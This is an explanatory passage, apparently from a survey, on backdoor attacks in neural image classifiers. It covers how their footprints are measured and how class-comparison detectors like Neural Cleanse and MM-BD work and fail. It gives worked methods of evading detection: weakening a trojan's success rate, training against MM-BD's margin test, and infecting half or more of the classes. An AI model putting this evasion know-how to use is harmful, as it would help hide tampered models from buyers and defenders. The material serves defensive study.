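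The two scores can take different values for the same trojan, as in this example where each picture has a single feature. Two clean birds lie at −1 and 1, two triggered trucks at 9 and 11, and two triggered cats also at 9 and 11. Each group has S = 1, and the centre of each triggered group is 10 away from the birds' centre, so both source classes have a DBI of 2/10 and the CDBI is 0.2. The bird at 1 has a = 2 and b = 9, so its silhouette is 7/9, or 0.78, and the average over all six pictures is 0.84. The low CDBI and high average silhouette both indicate a loud trojan.

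If the cats move to −9 and −11, they are as far from the birds as before, and the CDBI is still 0.2. But the silhouette score drops to 0.08, because the triggered pictures are now far apart. The truck at 9, for instance, has an average distance of 13.3 to its own group and 9 to the birds, which gives it a silhouette of −0.33. An evaluator who used only the silhouette score would think the trojan had almost disappeared.

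WaNet's poisoned images split up similarly by source class. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, WaNet was the third stealthiest of nine attacks by silhouette score but the seventh by CDBI. Tajalli and colleagues warn that splitting up can worsen an attack's silhouette score, but here, as in the example, it seems to have improved the score.

Both scores also depend on how the researcher maps the features. The study computed them on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which is designed to keep neighbouring images together but doesn't preserve distances. CDBI values changed by 12–14% from one such map to another. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of attacks on the map agreed only moderately with the ranking on the original 512 features (a correlation of 0.52), so CDBI values from papers that used different maps aren't comparable.

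### Parameters

The parameter measurements concern the channels of a convolutional network, each of which applies one filter and maps where in the picture that filter responds. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines two ways to find the channels that a trojan uses.

Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears. For channel k and a set of N pictures,

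TAC(k) = (1/N) Σ ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(T(x))‖₂,

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's output for the clean picture and Fₖ(T(x)) its output for the triggered one.

The second measure, UCLC, needs only the weights. It is an upper bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the channel can magnify a change in the picture. A layer's spectral norm, σ(W), is the most that the layer can stretch any difference between two inputs. For channel k in layer l, with weights wₖ,

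UCLC(k) = ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁).

If two earlier layers can stretch a difference by factors of at most 2 and 1.5, and the channel itself by at most 2, the bound is their product, 6. Changing the picture by one unit then changes the channel's output by at most 6.

In a network trojaned with BadNets, Zheng and colleagues found that the channels with the highest TAC tended to have unusually high UCLC. Their defence, CLP, therefore removes any channel whose UCLC is far above the average for its layer. Without using any images, CLP cut the average ASR across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced accuracy by 0.67 percentage points.

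Tajalli and colleagues combine the two measures in the TAC–UCLC product (TUP). They divide a channel's TAC in the trojaned model by its TAC in a clean model trained on the same data, then multiply the ratio by the channel's UCLC:

TUP(k) = [TAC(k) in the trojaned model / TAC(k) in the clean model] × UCLC(k).

A large trigger disturbs even a clean network, and the division is meant to remove that part of the response. They describe a high TUP as a sign that a channel both responds to the trigger and strongly influences later layers. However, Zheng and colleagues' formula for UCLC includes only the channel and the layers before it, so it gives an upper bound on how much the input image can affect the channel but doesn't measure the channel's effect on the network's output.

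| Measurement | Smaller footprint | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ norms, PSNR, SSIM | Lower norms; higher PSNR and SSIM | Clean pictures, trigger |
| LPIPS | Lower | Clean pictures, trigger, a separate trained network |
| Silhouette, CDBI | Lower silhouette; higher CDBI | Clean pictures, known poisoned pictures, features |
| DSWD | Lower | Clean pictures, trigger, features, weights |
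| TAC | Lower | Clean pictures, trigger, channel outputs |
| UCLC | Lower | Weights |
| TUP | Lower | Everything TAC needs, weights, a clean model |

A trigger that is hard to see can leave a strong trace in the parameters. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 existing attacks against defences that include four pruning methods, which remove suspicious neurons. Pruning was much more effective against WaNet and BppAttack, which have less visible triggers, than against the older BadNets and Blend. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 after pruning was 2.6% for WaNet and 7.4% for BppAttack, but 33.9% for BadNets and 39.7% for Blend. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels has to produce a stronger response inside the network to work.

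For ten of the attacks, they also removed the neurons with the highest TAC. For each attack, some cut-off eliminated most of the trojan's effect while keeping accuracy high, so a fairly small set of neurons was responsible for that effect. The test uses the trigger, so it shows where the trojan is, but not whether a real defender would find it.

### Ten attacks in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues ran their main comparison on ResNet18 with four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. They trained nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, poisons no data, so it has one version per data set, bringing the total to 76 configurations. All ten attacks are single-target, so the results don't show what footprint an all-to-all attack would leave.

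The table gives each attack's average footprint as a position between 0, the smallest in its data set, and 1, the largest.

| Attack | What it changes or hides | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a small visible patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Adds a faint image over the picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
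| BppAttack | Reduces the number of colour levels | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Uses patches; makes triggered features resemble clean ones | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Does the same with a blended image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Keeps correct labels; adds a pattern typical of the target class | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Keeps correct labels; spreads the trojan over many neurons | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
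| DFST | Changes the picture's style | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Edits one neuron in most layers of a finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest trace in the inputs, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Grond came closest to leaving little trace in all three, but its input trace was still near the middle of the range, at 0.42. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek co-wrote both this study and the paper that introduced Grond, so a replication by another group would be useful.

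To find out whether the metrics are interchangeable, Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations between them, after reversing some metrics where necessary so that a larger value always meant a larger footprint. A correlation of +1 means that two metrics rank the configurations in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

| Metrics compared | Average within each data set | All data sets pooled (95% interval) |
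|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

An attack's trace in the inputs is therefore a poor predictor of its trace in the features. The negative correlation between inputs and parameters fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that faint triggers need strong internal responses, but the evidence for this correlation is weaker than the study's title implies. The 76 configurations aren't independent, because configurations of the same attack share a trigger. When Tajalli and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole attacks, the interval for the correlation included zero.

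The claim that metrics agree more within a space than across spaces is better supported. The average gap in agreement was 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62). Some of the agreement within spaces is automatic, since PSNR is calculated from MSE, and TUP from TAC and UCLC. Without PSNR, CDBI and TUP, the gap fell to 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.52).

The strongest disagreement across spaces was between ℓ₁ and TUP, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. This may be partly because TUP divides by the clean model's response to the trigger, which is usually larger for bigger triggers.

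Metrics outside this set can produce yet another ranking. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) proposes a stealth score based on how information about poisoned images changes during training. Among six attacks, BadNets consistently scored as highly stealthy, although its patch is plainly visible and Tajalli and colleagues found that it leaves large traces in both features and parameters.

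### When a small footprint misleads

A trojan may leave few traces simply because the network never learned the trigger. With 0.3% of Tiny-ImageNet poisoned, BppAttack's DSWD was 0.049, compared with 1.36 at 5% poisoning, which made the model look far stealthier in its features. But the trojan hardly worked at the lower rate, where its ASR was just 4.72%, compared with 98.43% at 5%.

The same thing can happen even when the settings stay the same. Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random seed, and its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The two runs with the weaker trojans had TUPs of 5.5 and 6.6, while the other three had TUPs between 8.9 and 9.6. An evaluator who had trained only one of the weaker models might have concluded that WaNet was stealthy, when the model had just not learned the trojan well.

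Some of the study's stealthiest configurations had a low ASR. The one with the smallest feature footprint, an Adap-Patch model, had an ASR of only 41.6%. The researchers therefore repeated their rankings without the 15 configurations whose ASR was below 60%, and then without the 25 below 80%. The same three attacks ranked as the stealthiest each time. However, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one of their eight configurations left at the 80% threshold.

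To check whether these two results were repeatable, Tajalli and colleagues retrained each surviving configuration 14 times with different seeds and target classes. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores across all 15 runs were between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest among 28 comparison models was 0.37. Grond's UCLC was between 3.44 and 4.60, while the lowest among the comparison models was 6.04. On DSWD and TAC, though, the two attacks overlapped with the comparison models. The check didn't include Adap-Blend or Narcissus, which came closer to them in the main results, because the comparison models all came from BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack.

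A single parameter measurement is also less reliable than a single feature measurement. Across training seeds, UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, compared with 1.4% for DSWD and 2.9% for the silhouette score. Ranking the four attacks in this test by UCLC gave essentially unrelated orders from one seed to the next. The study otherwise trained each configuration only once, so small differences in UCLC between attacks mean little.

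The choice of layer can also hide a trojan, as DFBA shows. On CIFAR-10, its UCLC was 17.8, against 10.7 for the next-highest attack, and its TAC was 413, against 14.3. Yet its TUP was only 10.2, lower than BadNets' 16.2. The reported TUP is an average over the channels in the last convolutional layer. If 511 channels have a TUP of 2 and one has a TUP of 500, the average is about 3. Checking the highest channel would reveal the outlier, provided that it was in the measured layer.

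A very low UCLC may itself be suspicious. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Grond's UCLC was 3.60, 41% below the clean model's 6.09. Tajalli and colleagues count this as a small footprint because they treat zero as the ideal, but a buyer would compare a suspect model with clean ones. These figures suggest that an inspector might be able to use such a low value as a clue, though the study did not test this. Whether it would work depends on how much clean models vary, and the study gives only one clean UCLC for each data set. The clue would probably be missing on Tiny-ImageNet, where Grond's UCLC was 4.33 and the clean model's was 4.19.

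### Other architectures

Tajalli and colleagues repeated parts of the study on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, another convolutional network, and ViT-Small, a transformer. The input footprints carry over, since they depend mainly on the trigger. The ranking of eight attacks by feature footprint on VGG16 was close to the one on ResNet18, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the correlation was only 0.35 for ViT-Small. WaNet and BppAttack barely worked on ViT-Small, with ASRs of 22.1% and 3.5%. Their small footprints there have the same explanation as BppAttack's on Tiny-ImageNet.

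The study has no parameter measurements for the transformer, because its formulas for TAC and UCLC apply to convolutional channels. Measuring a transformer's parameters would require comparable measures for its attention heads and other components. The study therefore doesn't support any claim that a trojan leaves little trace in a transformer's parameters. For VGG16, it has parameter results for only three attacks, too few to compare the rankings.

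### Footprints and defences

A footprint matters to a defender only if some defence can use it. Tajalli and colleagues ran the attacks against ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three of the defences try to reconstruct the trigger, including Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method. Four look for poisoned or triggered examples, and three try to repair the model. The researchers measured evasion of the repair methods by the ASR that remained after repair. They measured evasion of the detectors of poisoned examples by the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

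An attack that never worked can look easy to repair, and some data sets may be easier to defend than others. The researchers therefore used regression to remove the effects of the data set and of the attack success rate (ASR) before the defence, and then correlated the residuals for each footprint with the residuals for each defence's result.

The associations mostly followed how each defence works. Input metrics were most closely associated with the defences that reconstruct triggers, feature metrics with those that look for poisoned examples, and parameter metrics with pruning and repair. Some of this is expected because CLP, for example, uses UCLC to choose which channels to remove. No footprint predicted evasion of all ten defences.

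Repair methods can also vary in how well they work against the same trojan. DFBA is easy to prune because it relies on few neurons and its channels are conspicuous. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the four pruning methods reduced its average ASR to 5.0%, but two of the five methods that retrain the model left its ASR at 100%.

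## Finding a trojan by looking for one unusual class

A buyer can't make most of these footprint measurements, but can compare a model's classes with one another. If a white square makes the model label any picture "bird", a small change to a picture should be enough to produce that label, while the other nine labels should require a larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Neural Cleanse*. Researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026, and several later detectors also compare classes but measure something other than the size of the change.

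### Searching for the smallest patch

Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put other pictures into that class. It describes a patch by a mask m and a pattern Δ, and applies them to every pixel of a picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel unchanged, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and a value of 0.25 blends one quarter pattern with three quarters picture. A pixel's three colour values share one mask value, so for a CIFAR-10 picture the search adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

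For class t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives class t a low probability. If every mask value is 0 or 1, the L1 norm ‖m‖₁ is simply the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight λ sets the penalty for a larger patch. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures, which makes the sizes for different classes comparable.

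A trojan limits the size of the smallest patch that makes the network assign nearly any picture to the target class. If the attacker's trigger covers 16 pixels and works on nearly every picture, that patch needs no more than about 16 pixels. The other classes have no similar limit.

The search also produces a patch for every class of a clean model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the search amounts to looking for the smallest adversarial patch, and such patches can fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A working patch is therefore not evidence of a trojan. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) gives figures for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Neural Cleanse's patches for the target class worked on 99.64% of pictures in a clean model and on 99.34% to 99.52% in four trojaned ones. Only the patch sizes differed much, from 9,875 in the clean model to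 between 575 and 4,896 in the trojaned ones.

### From ten sizes to one decision

Suppose the search gives "bird" a norm of 12 and the other nine classes norms of 55, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65 and 70. Neural Cleanse then calculates an anomaly index for each class.

1. The median of the ten norms lies halfway between 60 and 61, at 60.5.
2. The distances from the median are 48.5, 5.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 9.5. Their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5.
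3. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4826 gives about 3.71. For normally distributed data, this factor puts the median absolute deviation on the same scale as a standard deviation.
4. The anomaly index of "bird" is 48.5/3.71, or about 13.1.

The threshold is 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model and identifies "bird" as the target class. An ordinary standard deviation would have worked less well, because the outlier inflates it. The ten norms have a mean of 56.5 and a standard deviation of 15.3, so "bird" is only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

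The class with a norm of 70 has an index of 9.5/3.71, or about 2.6, which is also above the threshold. Neural Cleanse ignores it because its norm is above the median. A large norm means a patch has to cover more of the picture to reach that class, whereas a trojan makes its target class easier to reach.

Wang, Yao and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to one class at a time. If a clean model's norms were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two deviations below the median. The chance of at least one class doing so would be about 21% with ten classes and 90% with 100. Real norms may not be normally distributed, but a fixed threshold of 2 doesn't adjust for the number of classes.

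### The original tests

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six trojaned models. They made four with the BadNets method, for classifying handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, and took two trojaned face classifiers from Liu and colleagues. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. Both classifiers from Liu and colleagues were made from the same clean model, so the test included only five clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

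In four of the trojaned models, Neural Cleanse flagged only the target class. It also flagged 23 clean classes in a face classifier with 1,283 classes, and one clean class in another with 2,622. The researchers don't regard these extra flags as a problem, because those classes are easier to push inputs into and the warning is useful. The extra flags matter more to a buyer who wants to know which class an attacker chose.

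The patch the search finds may be quite different from the attacker's trigger. In the BadNets models, it was in the same place as the trigger but somewhat smaller. In the two borrowed models it appeared elsewhere, and in one of them its norm was 311, against 3,481 for the real trigger. Detection still works because it needs only a small patch, but a repair based on the patch can leave the real trigger working. When the researchers used the patch to choose which neurons to remove from that model, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures.

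A full search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283-face classifier. A shortened search, which dropped most classes after a few steps, took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same index for the target class.

### The same comparison with other quantities

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) replaces the separate searches with a generator, a second network that produces a trigger for any class the inspector requests. It needs no clean pictures, because it reconstructs substitutes from the model itself. It trains the generator to produce triggers that make the model choose the requested class, and penalises triggers above a chosen size. It then scores each class by how far its trigger size falls below the median, relative to the spread of the sizes below the median, and again flags any score above 2. Five trojaned models scored between 3.15 and 6.91, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

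In *GangSweep*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020) also generate triggers with a network, but examine how these change the model's internal features. They found that the triggers generated for a trojaned model shift the features by a large amount that varies little from picture to picture. They designed the method partly for attacks with several triggers, and it needs no access to the training data.

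*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) looks for a trojan without reconstructing its trigger. It uses logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. For each class, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the input to make that class's logit exceed the next-highest one by as much as possible. It repeats this from 30 random starts and keeps the largest margin. The input needn't resemble a real picture, so the method requires no clean pictures and no guess about whether the trigger is a patch, a blend or a warp.

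They expect the target class to have an unusually large margin because the same trigger recurs in many training pictures, while real birds vary. Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier gives every training picture its label with a margin of at least τ. For a clean picture of a truck, the score for "truck" is then at least τ higher than the score for "bird". The same picture with the trigger is labelled "bird", so its score for "bird" is at least τ higher than its score for "truck". The trigger must therefore have changed the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. Deep networks aren't linear, so this example explains why the method might work but doesn't prove that it does.

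To judge the largest margin, r, MM-BD fits a curve to the margins of the other K − 1 classes, where K is the number of classes. If H₀(r) is the share of clean classes that should fall below r according to the curve, then

p = 1 − H₀(r)^(K−1).

MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin above 99% of the curve gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or 0.086, so the model isn't flagged. A margin above 99.5% of the curve lowers p to 0.044, which is enough to flag it. The exponent adjusts for the number of classes, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2 however many classes there are.

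| Detector | Quantity measured for a class | Suspicious value | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Norm of the smallest patch | Unusually small | Needed |
| DeepInspect | Size of generated triggers | Unusually small | Not needed |
| GangSweep | Feature shift caused by generated triggers | Large and consistent | No training data needed |
| MM-BD | Largest logit margin | Unusually large | Not needed |

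These methods assume that most classes are clean, so an infected one will stand out. Wang, Yao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't risk infecting many classes. But even a single infected class may not stand out.

### When the target class doesn't stand out

With a larger trigger, the smallest patch that works for the target class can also be larger, which makes the class harder to detect. If "bird" had a norm of 54 instead of 12 in the worked example, its index would be 1.75 and Neural Cleanse would pass the model. On traffic-sign pictures 32 pixels wide, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the 1,283-face classifier. The limit depends on the patch sizes of the clean classes, because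 the target class's patch has to be much smaller than theirs to be detected.

In traffic-sign tests by Chen, Fu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed square triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. But the researchers gave Neural Cleanse pictures that DeepInspect had reconstructed from the model, not real ones. The two methods performed comparably when both had real clean pictures, so DeepInspect is better mainly for a buyer who has no pictures.

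A person can at least see a large trigger, but *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse gave the trojaned models an index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class data set. The paper attributes these low scores to the L1 penalty, which steers the search towards small, local patches and away from patterns that cover the whole picture.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this sort of mismatch on CIFAR-10, with 30 clean models and 30 trojaned models for each attack. The table shows the percentage of models that each detector classified correctly. For a trojaned model, the detector also had to identify the target class.

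| Models | Neural Cleanse, one source class | Neural Cleanse, nine source classes | MM-BD, one source class | MM-BD, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Single-colour patch | 90.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 36.7 | 33.3 | 86.7 | 100 |
| One altered pixel | 56.7 | 36.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Faint chessboard | 66.7 | 100 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Clean | 56.7 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

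Neural Cleanse did well on the BadNets patches it was designed for and badly on blended ones. Its result for the one-pixel trigger is harder to explain, because such a trigger should need only a tiny mask. One possible reason is that this trigger worked on only about 91% of pictures, so a search that requires 99% has to add pixels, which makes the mask larger.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also warn that Neural Cleanse may fail when the trigger works on only one source class, because its search also uses images from the other classes. Their results support this only for the chessboard pattern. Wang, Yao and colleagues had already suggested searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked on handwritten digits but multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

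The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse, which had only ten clean pictures per class, whereas the original tests used the training set. But Wang, Xiang and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave Neural Cleanse the best results. MM-BD is their own method, so its lead needs confirmation from another group.

### Weak triggers

A trigger that works on few pictures is a more general difficulty, because it weakens the signal for most detectors. MM-BD caught ten of ten clean-label trojans when the average ASR was 94%, eight of ten at 88%, six of ten at 65% and one of ten at 11%. DeepInspect presents a similar result as a success. After repair, the triggers in its five trojaned models still worked on 7% to 10% of pictures, but all five models scored below 2 and would have passed inspection.

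In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) studied attackers who lower the ASR on purpose. They compared strong and weakened versions of the same trojans on three data sets, with four kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse and the three other detectors they tested classified the weakened models as clean. An attacker who keeps a copy of the model can still use a weakened trojan by trying many triggered pictures privately and submitting one that works. This would suit someone who uploads a single photograph of their choice, but would be much less useful to someone who needs a sticker on a stop sign to fool every passing car.

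An attacker who knows the detector and controls training may be able to evade it without lowering ASR. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a model to hide from MM-BD by shrinking the target class's margin and enlarging those of the other classes. The model had an ASR of 96.0%, and MM-BD did not flag it because its p-value of 0.34 was above the 0.05 threshold. Its clean accuracy fell from about 91% to 88.8%, and one pass through the training data took almost 11 hours.

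### When a clean class stands out

A model without a trojan can also have an unusually easy class. If "bird" had a norm of 50 in the worked example, its index would be 2.8 and Neural Cleanse would flag the model. That norm is only 17% below the median, but it counts as an outlier because the other classes' norms are so close together. The index measures only how unusual a class's norm is, so it can't show whether a trojan is the cause.

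*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls such weaknesses "natural" trojans. They can arise when a network learns a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit one just like a planted trojan, so an alarm about it can be useful to someone who wants a safe model. But it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model, or who is measuring how well a detector finds tampering.

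False alarms were common in the tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues. Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 models and seven of the ten clean Tiny-ImageNet models. MM-BD flagged four of the 30 and none of the ten. Its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was therefore about 13%, when its threshold should allow 5%, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fitting a curve to only nine margins. A stricter threshold of 0.005 eliminated the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowered the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

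These rates matter most when trojans are rare. Suppose a buyer checks 1,000 models, ten of which contain a BadNets patch. At the CIFAR-10 rates, both Neural Cleanse and MM-BD would flag all ten trojaned models, but Neural Cleanse would also flag about 429 clean ones and MM-BD about 132. With either method, most flagged models would be clean, and the buyer would need another test to find the trojaned ones.

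Unbalanced training data can also give a clean class an unusual margin. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when one class had far more pictures than the rest. It did worse on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. In that test, it flagged two of ten clean models and missed three of ten trojaned ones. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud models often have patterns that work on almost any input, and they describe ruling out such cases as an open problem.

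### Newer ways to search

Later inversion methods are mostly designed to find a wider range of triggers. TABOR adds penalties to the search to handle patches of different shapes and positions. FeatureRE searches the model's internal features, where a faint pattern over the whole picture may still cause a distinct change, and UNICORN searches both pixels and features. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, two more recent methods, BTI-DBF and BAN, make the feature search faster and more sensitive.

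In the CIFAR-10 tests with nine source classes, TABOR's wider search was better than Neural Cleanse at detecting one attack and worse at detecting another. TABOR identified 86.7% of the blended-patch models, compared with 33.3% for Neural Cleanse, but 73.3% of the BadNets models, compared with 96.7% for Neural Cleanse.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) compares a new inversion method with Neural Cleanse and two other older methods, and finds that some of the older ones do poorly on large triggers, such as a wave pattern across the picture. It also criticises reports that give only accuracy. If one class in ten is infected, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but its true positive rate, the share of infected classes it flags, is zero.

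Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested inversion on language models that classify reviews and questions. Its own method recovered the triggers most reliably, and the gap between it and the other methods was widest for a trigger three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some models but not in others.

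Some detectors judge each class against a fixed standard instead of against the other classes. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports near-perfect detection by one of these, DeBackdoor, although that detector missed the faint pattern in *Checkerboard*.

Despite its failures, Neural Cleanse catches some new attacks. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a trojan that appears when someone compresses a model by rounding its weights, and reports that Neural Cleanse easily detects most of the resulting models. Trigger inversion can still find a trojan inserted in a new way if the trigger is a small patch that works on almost every picture.

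Whether an attack evades Neural Cleanse can depend on which version the researchers ran. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) fixes the weight of the size penalty at 0.02, adds a penalty for uneven masks and runs 300 steps per class. The original Neural Cleanse adjusted the weight throughout the search and had no penalty for uneven masks. Each of these choices can change the size of the patches, and therefore the anomaly index.

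## When every target class behaves alike

Neural Cleanse compares a model's classes with one another, so it can find a trojan only if the trojan makes some class unusual. An attack that targets every class may leave none unusual. If each class has its own trigger, a small patch exists for every class, so all the patch norms may be small. If one trigger instead moves each class to the next, as in an all-to-all attack, no small patch sends every picture to the same class, so all the norms may be as large as in a clean model. The two cases are easy to confuse because Neural Cleanse passes the model in both.

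### A separate trigger for every class

Suppose an attacker gives three of the ten classes a trigger each. The search returns norms of 11, 12 and 13 for those classes, and 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 65 and 70 for the clean ones. The median is 59 and the median absolute deviation is 5, which becomes 7.41 after multiplying by 1.4826. The three infected classes have anomaly indices of 6.5, 6.3 and 6.2, far above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse catches all of them even though the trojan has more than one target.

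Now suppose seven classes are infected, with norms of 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13 and 14, and the three clean classes have norms of 58, 60 and 62. The median drops to 12.5 and the median absolute deviation to 1.5. The lowest norm has an index of 1.5/2.22, or 0.67, and the model passes. The clean classes are now the outliers, with indices between 20 and 22, but Neural Cleanse does not flag them because their norms are above the median.

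If all ten classes are infected and their norms are 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14, the lowest norm has an index of 1.35 and the model passes again. The table also includes two cases between three and seven infected classes. The clean class with a norm of 55 is infected first, then the one with a norm of 58, and each norm drops to 14.

| Infected classes | Median norm | Median absolute deviation | Index of the lowest norm | Result |
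|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 59 | 5 | 6.5 | Flagged |
| 4 of 10 | 59 | 8.5 | 3.8 | Flagged |
| 5 of 10 | 37 | 24.5 | 0.72 | Passed |
| 7 of 10 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | Passed |
| 10 of 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.35 | Passed |

The result changes between four and five infected classes because the median of ten numbers is the average of the fifth and sixth when sorted. With four infected classes, both of those numbers come from clean classes. With five, one comes from an infected class, so the median falls midway between the two groups and is about equally far from every class.

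Statisticians describe this with the breakdown point, the share of bad values an estimate can tolerate before they can move it arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since a single extreme value can do this. For the median and the median absolute deviation, it is 50%. Neural Cleanse therefore works when a minority of classes are infected and fails once half are. In a model with 1,000 classes, an attacker who relied on this effect would have to infect about 500.

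A test that also flagged unusually large norms would detect the model with seven infected classes, but it would wrongly identify the three clean classes as the targets. It would also raise more false alarms, because clean classes can have large norms by chance. The infected model's norms of about 12 are still far below the 60 or so of a clean model, but Neural Cleanse doesn't use that difference because it compares classes only within the model it is inspecting.

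### One trigger with many targets

Neural Cleanse searches for a "bird" patch that works on more than 99% of the pictures. In the all-to-all attack on the ten-class network, the white square makes the network label only automobiles as birds, so it works on one of the nine other classes, or about 11% of their pictures. The search has to find a different patch, which is likely to be about as large as the "bird" patch for a clean model. The same is true for the other nine target classes, so all the norms stay near 60.

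The attacker doesn't need ten targets for this. Suppose the square turns animals into trucks and vehicles into birds. It then works on 67% of the pictures that aren't trucks (six of nine classes) and 44% of those that aren't birds (four of nine). Both are well short of 99%. The norm for "truck" may fall somewhat, because the rest of the patch has to change the label of only the remaining third of the pictures, but it needn't fall to the size of the square.

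Searching each pair of source and target classes separately should help. Neural Cleanse suggested this for triggers that work on one source class. The table shows what an ideal search would find on ten classes if the attacker's triggers are the only small patches that work.

| Attack | Classes that a small patch reaches from every other class | Source–target pairs with a small patch |
|---|---|---|
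| Single-target | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Single-target, one source class | 0 of 10 | 1 of 90 |
| All-to-all | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 |
| A separate trigger for every class | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 |

Under an all-to-all attack, only ten of the 90 norms are small, which is well below the breakdown point, so the median rule should work again. It still fails if every class has its own trigger, because all 90 norms are then small. The pairwise search also takes a lot of computation, because a model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 pairs.

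### Tests with a shared trigger

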